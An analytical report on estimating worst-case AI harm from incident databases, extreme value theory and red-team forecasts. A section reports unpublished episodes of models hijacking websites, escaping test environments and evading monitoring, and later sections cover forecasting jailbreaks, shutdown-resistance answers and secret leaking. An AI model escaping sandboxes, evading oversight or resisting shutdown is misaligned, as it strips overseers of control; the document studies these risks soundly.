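### What severity scores leave out

Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, scored an early set of incidents for severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* sets out their definitions and results. Two annotators classified each incident independently. Above the lowest level, the scale counts harm that nearly happened as well as harm that did, so a near miss can get a high score.

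| Level | Definition, shortened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries, or material effects on finances, property, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
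| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | At most 1 |
| Unclear | Too little information to say | 16 |

The last figure for harm, "at most 1", follows from the other fields, which cover 100 incidents in all. Eight of the 100 involved a death, but at most seven can have scored "Severe" or "Critical", so at least one fatal incident got a lower score or no score. Paeth and colleagues say CSET's later work on definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but couldn't eliminate it.

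A hundred incidents are too few to show how severity is distributed across AI failures in general. Adding more would not fix the top of the severity scale, where an accident that killed 60 people and one that killed 6 million would both be "Critical". A separate field for deaths doesn't distinguish them either, because its only values are true, false and unclear. Annotators can fill in the field for total financial cost only when a report gives a figure.

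Statisticians call this top-coding. Income surveys do it when they put everyone above some level in a single group, which makes the largest incomes impossible to recover. A planner who reads "Critical" and pictures the smallest disaster that would qualify is treating the category's minimum as the worst case, even though the category has no upper limit. This would happen even if the database had recorded every event.

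The MIT tracker's top level, "Catastrophic", has the same limitation. A language model assigns the tracker's scores, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that they match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' scores match each other. The "Negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being scored, so a fatal car crash can count as "Negligible" for financial loss if no article mentioned the cost. This is partly why the tracker's charts will show many negligible harms.

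Harm spread thinly over many people may never be scored. Suppose a pricing algorithm overcharges 100 million customers by $10 each. The total loss is $1 billion, yet no customer has much reason to complain, and there would be no single incident to rate on the MIT scale. The AI Incident Database includes some cases of harm to society, such as a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say such cases are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others. Anyone who uses incident records to set a ceiling on total harm, rather than on the worst single event, should expect that ceiling to be far too low.

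### Which way missing events move the maximum

If a database's entries are accurate, leaving events out can lower the largest recorded harm but never raise it. Omissions can move averages and proportions in either direction. A database can therefore make AI look more dangerous than it is and still miss the worst harm AI has caused.

Suppose that AI systems cause 10,000 minor, 1,000 moderate and 10 severe events, and that journalists are much more likely to write about the severe ones.

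| Severity | Actual events | Share recorded | Recorded events | Share of all actual events | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 90.8% | 70.5% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 9.1% | 28.2% |
| Severe | 10 | 90% | 9 | 0.09% | 1.3% |

Severe events make up 0.09% of all events but 1.3% of those recorded, so someone who read the whole database would think they were 14 times as common as they are. The database also has a 90% chance of including the worst event, so a planner could reasonably treat the worst recorded harm as the worst so far.

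Now suppose companies and governments try to keep the severe events secret, and the database records only 20% of them. On average, it will contain two of the ten, which make up about 0.28% of its entries, still three times the true proportion. But the worst event has an 80% chance of being missing. If each event has an independent chance of being recorded, there is about a one in nine chance (0.8¹⁰) that the database will contain no severe events and its worst entry will be a moderate one.

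An analyst who somehow knew that the database recorded 20% of severe events could divide the two recorded events by 0.2 and estimate that ten had occurred. The analyst couldn't correct the maximum loss this way, because the recording rate doesn't show how bad the eight missing events were. Missing the worst event would hardly change the planner's ceiling if all ten caused losses of about $1 billion, but it could make the ceiling 50 times too low if nine caused losses of $1 billion and one a loss of $50 billion.

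Which version is closer to reality probably depends on the kind of harm. A thousand deaths in one city would be very hard to hide, though investigators might fail to trace them to an AI system. A state that used AI to steal another state's secrets would try to hide the theft, and the victim might keep quiet too. So the record is probably a better guide to the worst car crash than to the worst cyberattack.

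Researchers could try to estimate how many events two databases have both missed by comparing them, as epidemiologists do with disease registers. Suppose one database has 300 events, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 30% of the second's events, so it might contain about 30% of all events, which would make the true total about 1,000 (300 × 200 / 60).

This method works only if an event's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, so well-publicised events are likely to be in both. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low. It would also do little to find attacks that never reached the news, because neither database would have them.

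### What companies tell investors

Companies know about failures that outsiders never see, so their disclosures might fill some of the gaps. US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved told investors before and after each incident.

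For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. They disclosed risks much more often when the failures could cost them money. They had not disclosed the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, compared with 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

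Disclosure is improving, with the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a planner cannot tell how large an error could be from a filing that warns of "errors" in AI products. A serious harm to other people may also be too small relative to revenue to matter to investors in a company like Alphabet. And three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which was not in the sample, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

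Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents already in the databases, so their results can't show how many others the companies kept to themselves. The results do show that securities filings would be little help in finding those incidents.

### The unpublished episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour by advanced models. The models had hijacked websites, escaped from closed test environments and tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the episodes were not yet public. By then, the AI Incident Database had recorded fewer than 1,700 incidents of all kinds, less than a tenth as many.

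These episodes are weaker evidence that records miss severe events than they first appear. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and many came from internal tests, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the OECD's terms, most would be hazards at worst. Companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests can also easily reach large numbers of episodes. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 episodes.

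The people who spoke to Mills said the episodes were comparable to those OpenAI had recently disclosed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the worst episode the company had seen, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, was already public. If that is right, publishing the whole backlog would multiply the number of entries without changing the worst one, much as recording more minor events would in the invented example.

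That reassurance comes from unnamed sources and from the head of a company that journalists and researchers were investigating. The company had not finished its own review, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow. The report is good evidence that public databases miss a great many AI failures, but weak evidence about whether they miss the worst ones.

### How to classify the Binance theft

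In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Deutscher (2026) reported the theft on 30 October in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*. The theft was easy to detect and publicise, but the maintainers of an AI incident database would find it hard to decide whether it was an AI incident.

Early coverage suggested that the Binance theft was a sign of AI hacking. On the day Deutscher's article appeared, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a cybersecurity expert's warning that a wave of such attacks was coming. Binance published a different account within a week. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarised Binance as saying that the hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer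 tool and one of its internal AI tools. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, covered the same account under a headline blaming employees' "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software with little human checking.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert said that the company's own AI tools had become part of the hack. But the hack also involved a fake job interview, which doesn't require AI, so AI may have been only one part of a mostly conventional theft.

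The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in a harm, so its editors could easily admit the theft. The OECD's definition includes AI use that leads to harm indirectly, so it probably covers the theft too. A stricter editor might ask whether the hackers would have failed without the AI tool, but Paeth and colleagues note that such questions can be impossible to answer. The OECD monitor might also record the theft twice, because Constantin's article came five days after the first reports, outside the monitor's four-day window.

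A duplicate entry would inflate the count of incidents without changing the maximum, but admitting the Binance theft could change the maximum greatly. If the largest theft already in a database were $500 million, adding the Binance theft would raise the maximum more than twelvefold, even though AI systems would be no more dangerous than before. An insurer that used the largest recorded theft as its severity ceiling would be relying on an editor's judgement about one internal tool.

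Paeth and colleagues report that some annotators of the AI Incident Database already label the technical causes of a failure as "known" or "potential". Editors could label AI's role in causing the harm the same way. An insurer could then look up the largest loss with and without the doubtful cases. For thefts, the two figures might differ by billions of dollars.

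## Estimating the tail from past events

Insurers and flood engineers regularly plan for events larger than any on record. They use the sizes of past events to estimate how quickly larger ones become rarer, then extend that pattern past the largest one. According to the fourth premise of the case for concern, this method doesn't work for new AI capabilities. It might still work for kinds of harm AI has already caused on a smaller scale.

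### Two estimates that need no model of the tail

Suppose a database holds n incidents and will gain m more. If the incidents are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their sizes is equally likely, then the largest of all n + m is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is a new one is m/(n + m). A database of 1,700 incidents therefore has an even chance of getting a new worst case from its next 1,700.

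The AI Incident Database holds about 1,700 incidents and, at its recent pace, would double in about four years. A planner who treats the worst recorded event as the ceiling therefore has a roughly even chance of seeing a recorded incident exceed it in that time, even if AI gets no more dangerous. The chance is already 9% after another 170 incidents (170/1,870). These odds are the same however harm is distributed, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the new record, which could exceed the old one slightly or a thousandfold.

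The second estimate, known as the rule of three, applies when a certain kind of event has never happened. Suppose that none of 2,000 incidents was catastrophic, and that each independently had the same chance p of being catastrophic. The chance of seeing no catastrophes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Statisticians would usually reject any higher rate, because that outcome would then have less than a 5% chance. A rate of 0.15% would produce about 30 catastrophes in the next 20,000 incidents.

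Thirty catastrophes in the next 20,000 incidents is the most that is comfortably consistent with the record, so it would be a poor forecast. A rate of 0.035% would produce no catastrophes in 2,000 incidents half the time, and about seven in the next 20,000. A rate of zero fits the record best, but 2,000 incidents without a catastrophe are far from enough to conclude that catastrophes don't happen.

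### Extreme value theory

To estimate how much worse the next record might be, statisticians need a model of the tail, meaning a distribution's rare, largest outcomes. Extreme value theory provides one. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) compares it with the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent observations tend to follow a bell curve. Extreme value theory similarly describes the distributions that the largest observations tend to follow.

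In the block maxima method, the analyst divides the record into blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest loss from each. Under fairly mild conditions, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three types as the blocks get longer. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes them by their tails. The Gumbel tail shrinks exponentially. The Fréchet tail is heavy, which means it shrinks so slowly that a few events can account for most of the total harm. The Weibull tail stops at a fixed limit. The shape parameter ξ is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull.

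Block maxima waste data, because a year with five enormous losses contributes only one of them. The alternative is to keep every loss above some high threshold, which *Beyond the Norm* (2025) recommends as the more efficient use of rare events. If the threshold is high enough, the losses above it approximately follow what statisticians call the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that one of these losses is larger than x is

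P(loss > x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where u is the threshold, σ is a scale that sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ).

In this example, the threshold u and the scale σ are both $1 million. Setting the probability to 1/10,000 and solving for x gives the loss that only one in 10,000 losses above the threshold exceeds, which is x = u + σ(10,000^ξ − 1)/ξ. If ξ is 0.5, then 10,000^ξ is 100, and x is 1 + 2 × 99, or $199 million. The table compares three values of ξ. Its middle columns show how many of an analyst's 50 losses above the threshold should be expected to exceed each of two higher levels.

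| ξ | Of 50 losses, number above $2 million | Of 50 losses, number above $11 million | Loss that 1 in 10,000 exceeds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.002 | About $10 million | $2 million |
| 0.5 | 22 | 1.4 | $199 million | $3 million |
| 1 | 25 | 4.5 | $10 billion | Infinite |

The model's average loss is finite only when ξ is below 1, and its variance only when ξ is below 0.5. Real losses are always finite, so an infinite average means that the average of the losses so far will tend to keep rising as larger ones arrive, until it reaches a limit that the model leaves out, such as the total wealth available to lose.

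The three rows imply very different ceilings but look similar over the range where most of the data lie. An analyst who found three losses above $11 million could rule out a ξ of zero. But three such losses would occur about 11% of the time if ξ were 0.5 and 17% of the time if it were 1, so the count would barely help the analyst choose between those two values.

Using the exact size of every loss helps, but the estimate of ξ can still be very uncertain. In large samples, its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. A file of 300 losses might have only 50 above a suitable threshold. If the estimate of ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.21, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92. With the scale held at $1 million, the one-in-10,000 loss could be anything from about $15 million to $5 billion. A lower threshold would add more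 data, but the added losses would be more ordinary and may follow a different pattern from the extreme ones.

A negative ξ implies a maximum possible value. With the same threshold and scale, a ξ of −0.5 implies that no loss can exceed $3 million. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) used the method to measure discrimination by machine-learning models, and 62 of its 80 fits had a negative ξ. A finite limit is plausible for a score that has a natural maximum. For financial losses or deaths, it might only mean that the sample contained no very large ones, in which case a planner who trusted the limit would underestimate the worst case.

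### How likely was 11 September?

The best-known application of these ideas to deliberate human harm shows that they can also raise the estimated upper limit on harm. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Their database listed 13,274 deadly attacks. They counted the 2001 attack as 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York, and removed it from the data. The largest remaining event was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people.

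A simplified version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least ten people. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern equivalent here to a ξ of about 0.71. Under that pattern, the chance that an attack in this group kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one attack that large among the 994 is about 32%.

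To allow for uncertainty in the fit, Clauset and Woodard then drew 10,000 new samples from the data at random, with replacement, fitted the tail to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other tail shapes whose probabilities eventually fall faster than a power law's.

| Tail model | Probability of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
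| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard could not determine from statistical tests which model was right, so they reported a range of 11–35%. All four estimates are too high to call the attack a freak event. A planner who had used the largest other attack as an upper limit would have prepared for about 500 deaths, although every model gave a substantial chance of an attack more than five times as deadly.

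Some of those data came from after 2001, so the planner could not have run that analysis before the attack. But Clauset and Woodard also fitted the power law only to attacks before 1998, most of them international, and got 47.5%. Records that ended more than three years before the attack were therefore enough to show that an attack of that size was plausible.

The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the assumed number of attacks. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the level of 2007, the models gave a 19–46% chance of another attack the size of 11 September. With 400 a year the range was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. No attack in that decade is generally thought to have killed as many people as 11 September, which fits the scenarios with 400 and 2,000 attacks a year well but doesn't settle which tail model is best. Planners estimating AI harm likewise need a forecast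 of how many incidents there will be as well as a model of how severe they get.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reported that contributors to the journal's discussion of the paper had questioned both its treatment of extreme events and its assumption that attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophe. They generated samples of 1,000 points and calculated 90% intervals for that probability. In four of their six set-ups, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. A planner with 1,000 clean observations could therefore still be much too confident about the tail.

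### Losses from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are probably a closer comparison for AI incidents, since both involve software that many organisations share. Losses from cyberattacks also seem to have a heavier tail than deaths from terrorism.

In 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, economists at the International Monetary Fund, applied the block maxima method to company losses. The median reported loss was about $0.4 million, but they estimated that the largest loss in a country in a typical year was $141 million, and that a loss of $2.5 billion would occur once every ten years. A planner could extend the same curve to estimate that a loss of $6.3 billion, the size of the Binance theft, would occur about once every 20 years. This estimate could have been made more than two years before the theft.

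The curve becomes much less reliable further out. The technical annex to the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024) starts with 6,949 losses in 13 countries but keeps only the largest loss per country per year, which leaves at most 143 data points. Six versions of the model gave values of ξ from 0.88 to 2.12, and the preferred version gave 1.32. If the once-in-ten-years loss is $2.5 billion, the once-in-a-century loss would be about $20 billion at the lowest ξ and more than $300 billion at the highest.

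The tail looks at least as heavy when estimated from individual losses instead of annual maxima. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found that losses in most industries and categories had tails heavy enough to imply an infinite average. For example, 113 cases of unauthorised data collection had a median loss of $0.45 million and an average of nearly $55 million. An insurer that priced policies from the average of a few early cases could have badly mispriced them.

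For a planner, the worst single-company loss may matter less than an attack that hits thousands of companies at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied such events using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They had a language model group the claims by cause, yielding more than 150 events with at least two victims each. They measured each event by its number of victims because the claims didn't show full economic losses. A power law fitted these counts well, with an exponent equivalent to a ξ of about 1.35, close to the IMF's preferred figure, but a log-normal tail fitted about equally well.

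Henderson and colleagues estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, would happen on average every 206 years. They put its cost at about $200 billion and concluded that the insurance industry could cope. But the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years, so the data barely constrain it. They also describe the $200 billion as an upper bound, although a power law has none. By their figures, an event 1,000 times the size of the MOVEit breach would cost about $2 trillion and happen on average every 906 years.

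These values of ξ can be used with the earlier result about broken records to estimate how far a new record might exceed the old one. If the tail follows a power law, the chance that a record-breaking event is at least r times the old record is r^(−1/ξ). With a ξ of 1.35, half of record-breaking events would be at least 2.5 times the old record, and one in ten would be at least 22 times. With the terrorism study's ξ of 0.71, one in ten would be at least five times the old record, which is roughly how far the 11 September attacks exceeded the next-largest attack. A planner who believes AI losses resemble cyber losses has good reason to set the ceiling far above the worst recorded loss.

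### Whether AI incidents meet the assumptions

To extrapolate like this, an analyst has to assume that the events are independent, the process behind them is stable, the database's coverage is known, and everyone measures harm the same way. None of these assumptions holds well for AI incident data.

AI incidents often share a cause. If one faulty chatbot accounts for ten entries, an analyst may learn little more from those ten than from one. Suppose the 2,000 incidents in the earlier example all came in groups of ten, with a catastrophe affecting a whole group at once. The 2,000 incidents without a catastrophe would then count as only 200 independent observations, and the rule of three would allow a rate as high as 1.5%, or 300 catastrophic incidents in the next 20,000. Editors can reduce the problem by merging duplicate reports and grouping incidents by system, but they can't do much about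 how many products now use the same few companies' models.

The tail's stability is doubtful even in the closest comparisons. The IMF economists estimated a once-in-ten-years loss of $536 million for 2017 and nearly five times that for 2021. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the tail of data breaches caused by hacking was growing heavier. For AI, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) studied autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 and found that their frequency had levelled off. Giving more weight to severe incidents produced a slight upward trend, just short of conventional significance (p = 0.078). A few bad accidents could have caused that trend, since 96% of the incidents had one of the two lowest ratings. An analyst can add a gradual trend to the model, but a new capability may start a different process.

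If the database misses large and small losses equally often, the analyst will underestimate how many losses there are but still get the shape of the tail right. Incomplete coverage is a serious problem when large losses are more likely to be missing. In the row of the worked example where ξ is 1, suppose a loss 100 times as large is only a tenth as likely to enter the database, because the victims have more reason to keep it quiet. The recorded losses will then look as if ξ were about 0.67, and the one-in-10,000 loss will appear to be $464 million instead of $10 billion. More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If journalists instead pick up large losses more readily than small ones, the estimated ceiling will be too high.

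The most basic obstacle is that a tail model needs amounts, such as dollars or deaths, and AI incident databases mostly provide categories. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose severity ratings ran from 0 to 5 in the version they used. They used the ratings only to rank incidents, since nothing shows that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5. Those ten losses would determine ξ, but because the scale stops at 5, the ratings don't show how much they differ in size.

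Cyber researchers had a similar difficulty with a larger dataset. Malavasi and colleagues began with 132,126 events, but fewer than 3% had both a loss figure and the company details they needed. The same proportion of the AI Incident Database would be about 50 incidents, the sample size in the worked example before any threshold is applied.

Deaths are easier to count than financial losses, so an analyst could try fitting a tail to the fatal incidents. But the analyst would first have to split up entries that combine several incidents, such as the one on Tesla's Autopilot. The resulting data would pool car crashes with suicides and medical errors, and there is little reason to expect these to share a tail.

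### Existing models of AI losses

Nobody appears to have published an extreme value model fitted to AI incidents. Giudici and colleagues came closest to describing how severity is distributed, but their index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity ratings. Environmental harm scored highest on it despite having the lowest severity score of the ten types of harm they studied, which is possible because incidents can be concentrated at the bottom of the scale as well as at the top. They warn that the index doesn't show which harms are worst, so a planner shouldn't use it to set an upper limit on harm.

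Other researchers have proposed formulas for AI losses that don't model the tail. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm given how automated the system is, and the average severity of that harm. If AI losses have tails as heavy as those of cyber losses, the average severity is infinite, and so is the expected loss.

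Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. For severity they use $500 million, their estimate of the most the firm could have lost, which is only 14% above the actual loss. This may be a sensible ceiling for Knight, because the failure nearly exhausted the firm's capital and a company can't lose much more than it has. It would be a poor ceiling for a fault that struck many trading firms at once, or for an AI system that mainly harmed people outside the company.

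Insurers might look to cyber insurance for the missing numbers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price cover for AI agents, uses a large public database of cyber incidents to check that it has included the right kinds of loss. It explicitly declines to estimate from those records how often AI agents will cause claims, which seems right. Using the records to estimate the shape of the tail would make little sense for self-driving cars, but it is easier to defend at least for hacking with AI, where the victims and the systems under attack are much the same as before.

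Better data would make it possible to fit a tail directly for some harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers build a shared incident database that combines public reports with policyholders' private data. Claims files record amounts of money, and insurers know how many customers they cover, so the database would help both to measure harm and to cover more of the incidents. But insurers would see only insured losses, and a policy's limit caps what they pay. Someone who fitted a tail to the payments could mistake the policy limits for a limit on the harm.

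### Losses that begin at a threshold

All the methods so far assume that small losses carry information about large ones. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers a system in which they might not. The system's behaviour depends on a single quantity that varies at random. Perrier doesn't specify this quantity but suggests it could be the computing power used in training, how independently the system acts, or the strength of attacks on it. The system is stable and the loss is zero until the quantity crosses a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large.

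Perrier's central result links the size of the loss to how far the quantity goes past the threshold. If going further past the threshold always causes a larger loss, then the chance of a loss above y equals the chance that the quantity passes the threshold by more than the distance that causes a loss of y. For example, if the loss is proportional to the distance raised to a power k, that distance is proportional to y^(1/k). An analyst who knew how the quantity varied could then calculate the distribution of losses without having observed any.

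Perrier says that losses in such a system will have a heavy, Pareto-like tail, but the model doesn't guarantee this. When the loss is proportional to the distance past the threshold, its tail depends on how the quantity is distributed. If the chance of going further past the threshold falls exponentially with distance, the chance of a larger loss also falls exponentially, and ξ is zero. If the quantity has a maximum, so does the loss. A heavy tail appears when the quantity has a heavy tail, or when losses grow without limit as the quantity approaches the critical value from above. Perrier discusses both possibilities but mixes them together in the proof. They would call for different precautions, because in the second case a system that had only just crossed the threshold would be the most dangerous.

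The paper has no data, and nobody has identified a quantity in a real AI system that behaves this way. It is useful because it shows how a record could fail completely. Suppose the quantity follows a bell curve and the critical value is 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Each trial then has a 0.023% chance of crossing that value, and there is a 63% chance that none of 2,000 trials will cross it. In that case, the analyst would have 2,000 zeros and no tail to fit. The rule of three would still give a valid upper limit on the rate of crossings (0.15%), but it would not indicate how large the first loss might be. To estimate that, the analyst would have to understand what happens once the quantity crosses the critical value.

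## What red-team findings can and cannot bound

When incident databases contain no cases of a type of harm, planners can have red teams look for it before a model hurts anyone. If red teams could reliably find the worst a model can do, the gaps in incident databases would matter much less.

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, such as leak a customer's data, whatever it did in every other test. A failed attack is only weak evidence that it can't, since a different wording, another try or a more skilled tester might have worked. By the rule of three, if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% confidence limit on the success rate is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in the next million attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, testers would need about three billion failures in a row.

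Any limit inferred from red-team findings holds only if later attempts resemble those in the test. But once a model is in use, users send it far more queries than testers did, attackers may put more skill or effort into elicitation, and the model may act differently than it did in a staged setting. Whether its outputs or actions cause harm also depends on people, materials and defences that most tests leave out.

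### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a method for forecasting, from 100 attempts that all failed, whether any of 100,000 similar attempts would succeed.

Their method works because queries that fail to produce a harmful answer can differ in how likely they were to produce one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that were both refused might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and a test that samples one answer to each can't tell them apart.

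The forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or, for one exact wording, by reading the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
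4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Based on extreme value theory, Jones and colleagues expect the highest scores to have a Gumbel tail, which shrinks exponentially. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score would therefore fall linearly as that score rises. For the highest-scoring query, −log p, where p is the original probability, would shrink by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

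In the invented example below, that factor is two. Testers with 1,000 queries could measure the top two rows and would have to forecast the others.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 |

If the testers sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a harmful one, so they would almost certainly report a clean result. Yet across 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about one in three, and the riskiest query alone has a 10% chance of producing one.

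### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries seeking harmful information about ten chemicals and nine biological substances. They forecast from sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then checked the results against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a stand-in for useful instructions.

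They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influence its forecast of extreme ones. Their forecasts of worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the queries in use, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a developer might rely on them when deciding to release a model.

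Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour frequency, their term for how often a query would exceed a set elicitation probability. Their third target, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one harmful output when every query gets one answer. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal baseline |
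|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, is hard to reconcile with the 72% success rate unless some forecasts were very far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A safety team would want to know which forecasts those were, but the method can't identify them because it gives no uncertainty range.

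The method also did reasonably well on questions about misaligned actions, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no test input had yet raised that probability above 50%. In those cases, the method was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does on open-ended tasks.

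All these results assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for a developer who tests on a random sample of last month's traffic and expects next month's to look the same, but it is a poor assumption about an attacker, who learns from each refusal and changes approach. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would require a factor of a million.

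A more basic limitation for setting a severity ceiling is that the method forecasts how likely a behaviour is, not how much harm it would cause. Researchers must choose the behaviour in advance, and the calculation is the same whether it is an insult or a recipe for a weapon. A 10% chance of a harmful answer may be a good reason to delay a release, but it does not help a planner decide whether to prepare for ten deaths or ten thousand.

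### Training models to fail predictably

A small test can mislead even when its queries come from the right distribution, because it may contain none of a rare and dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this using users' chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They used the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

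Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecaster can't always fix this, because a model's behaviour on common inputs may carry little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

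This can go wrong because a model can become more predictable by becoming reliably bad. In one run without precautions, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest chance of the model leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a risk score.

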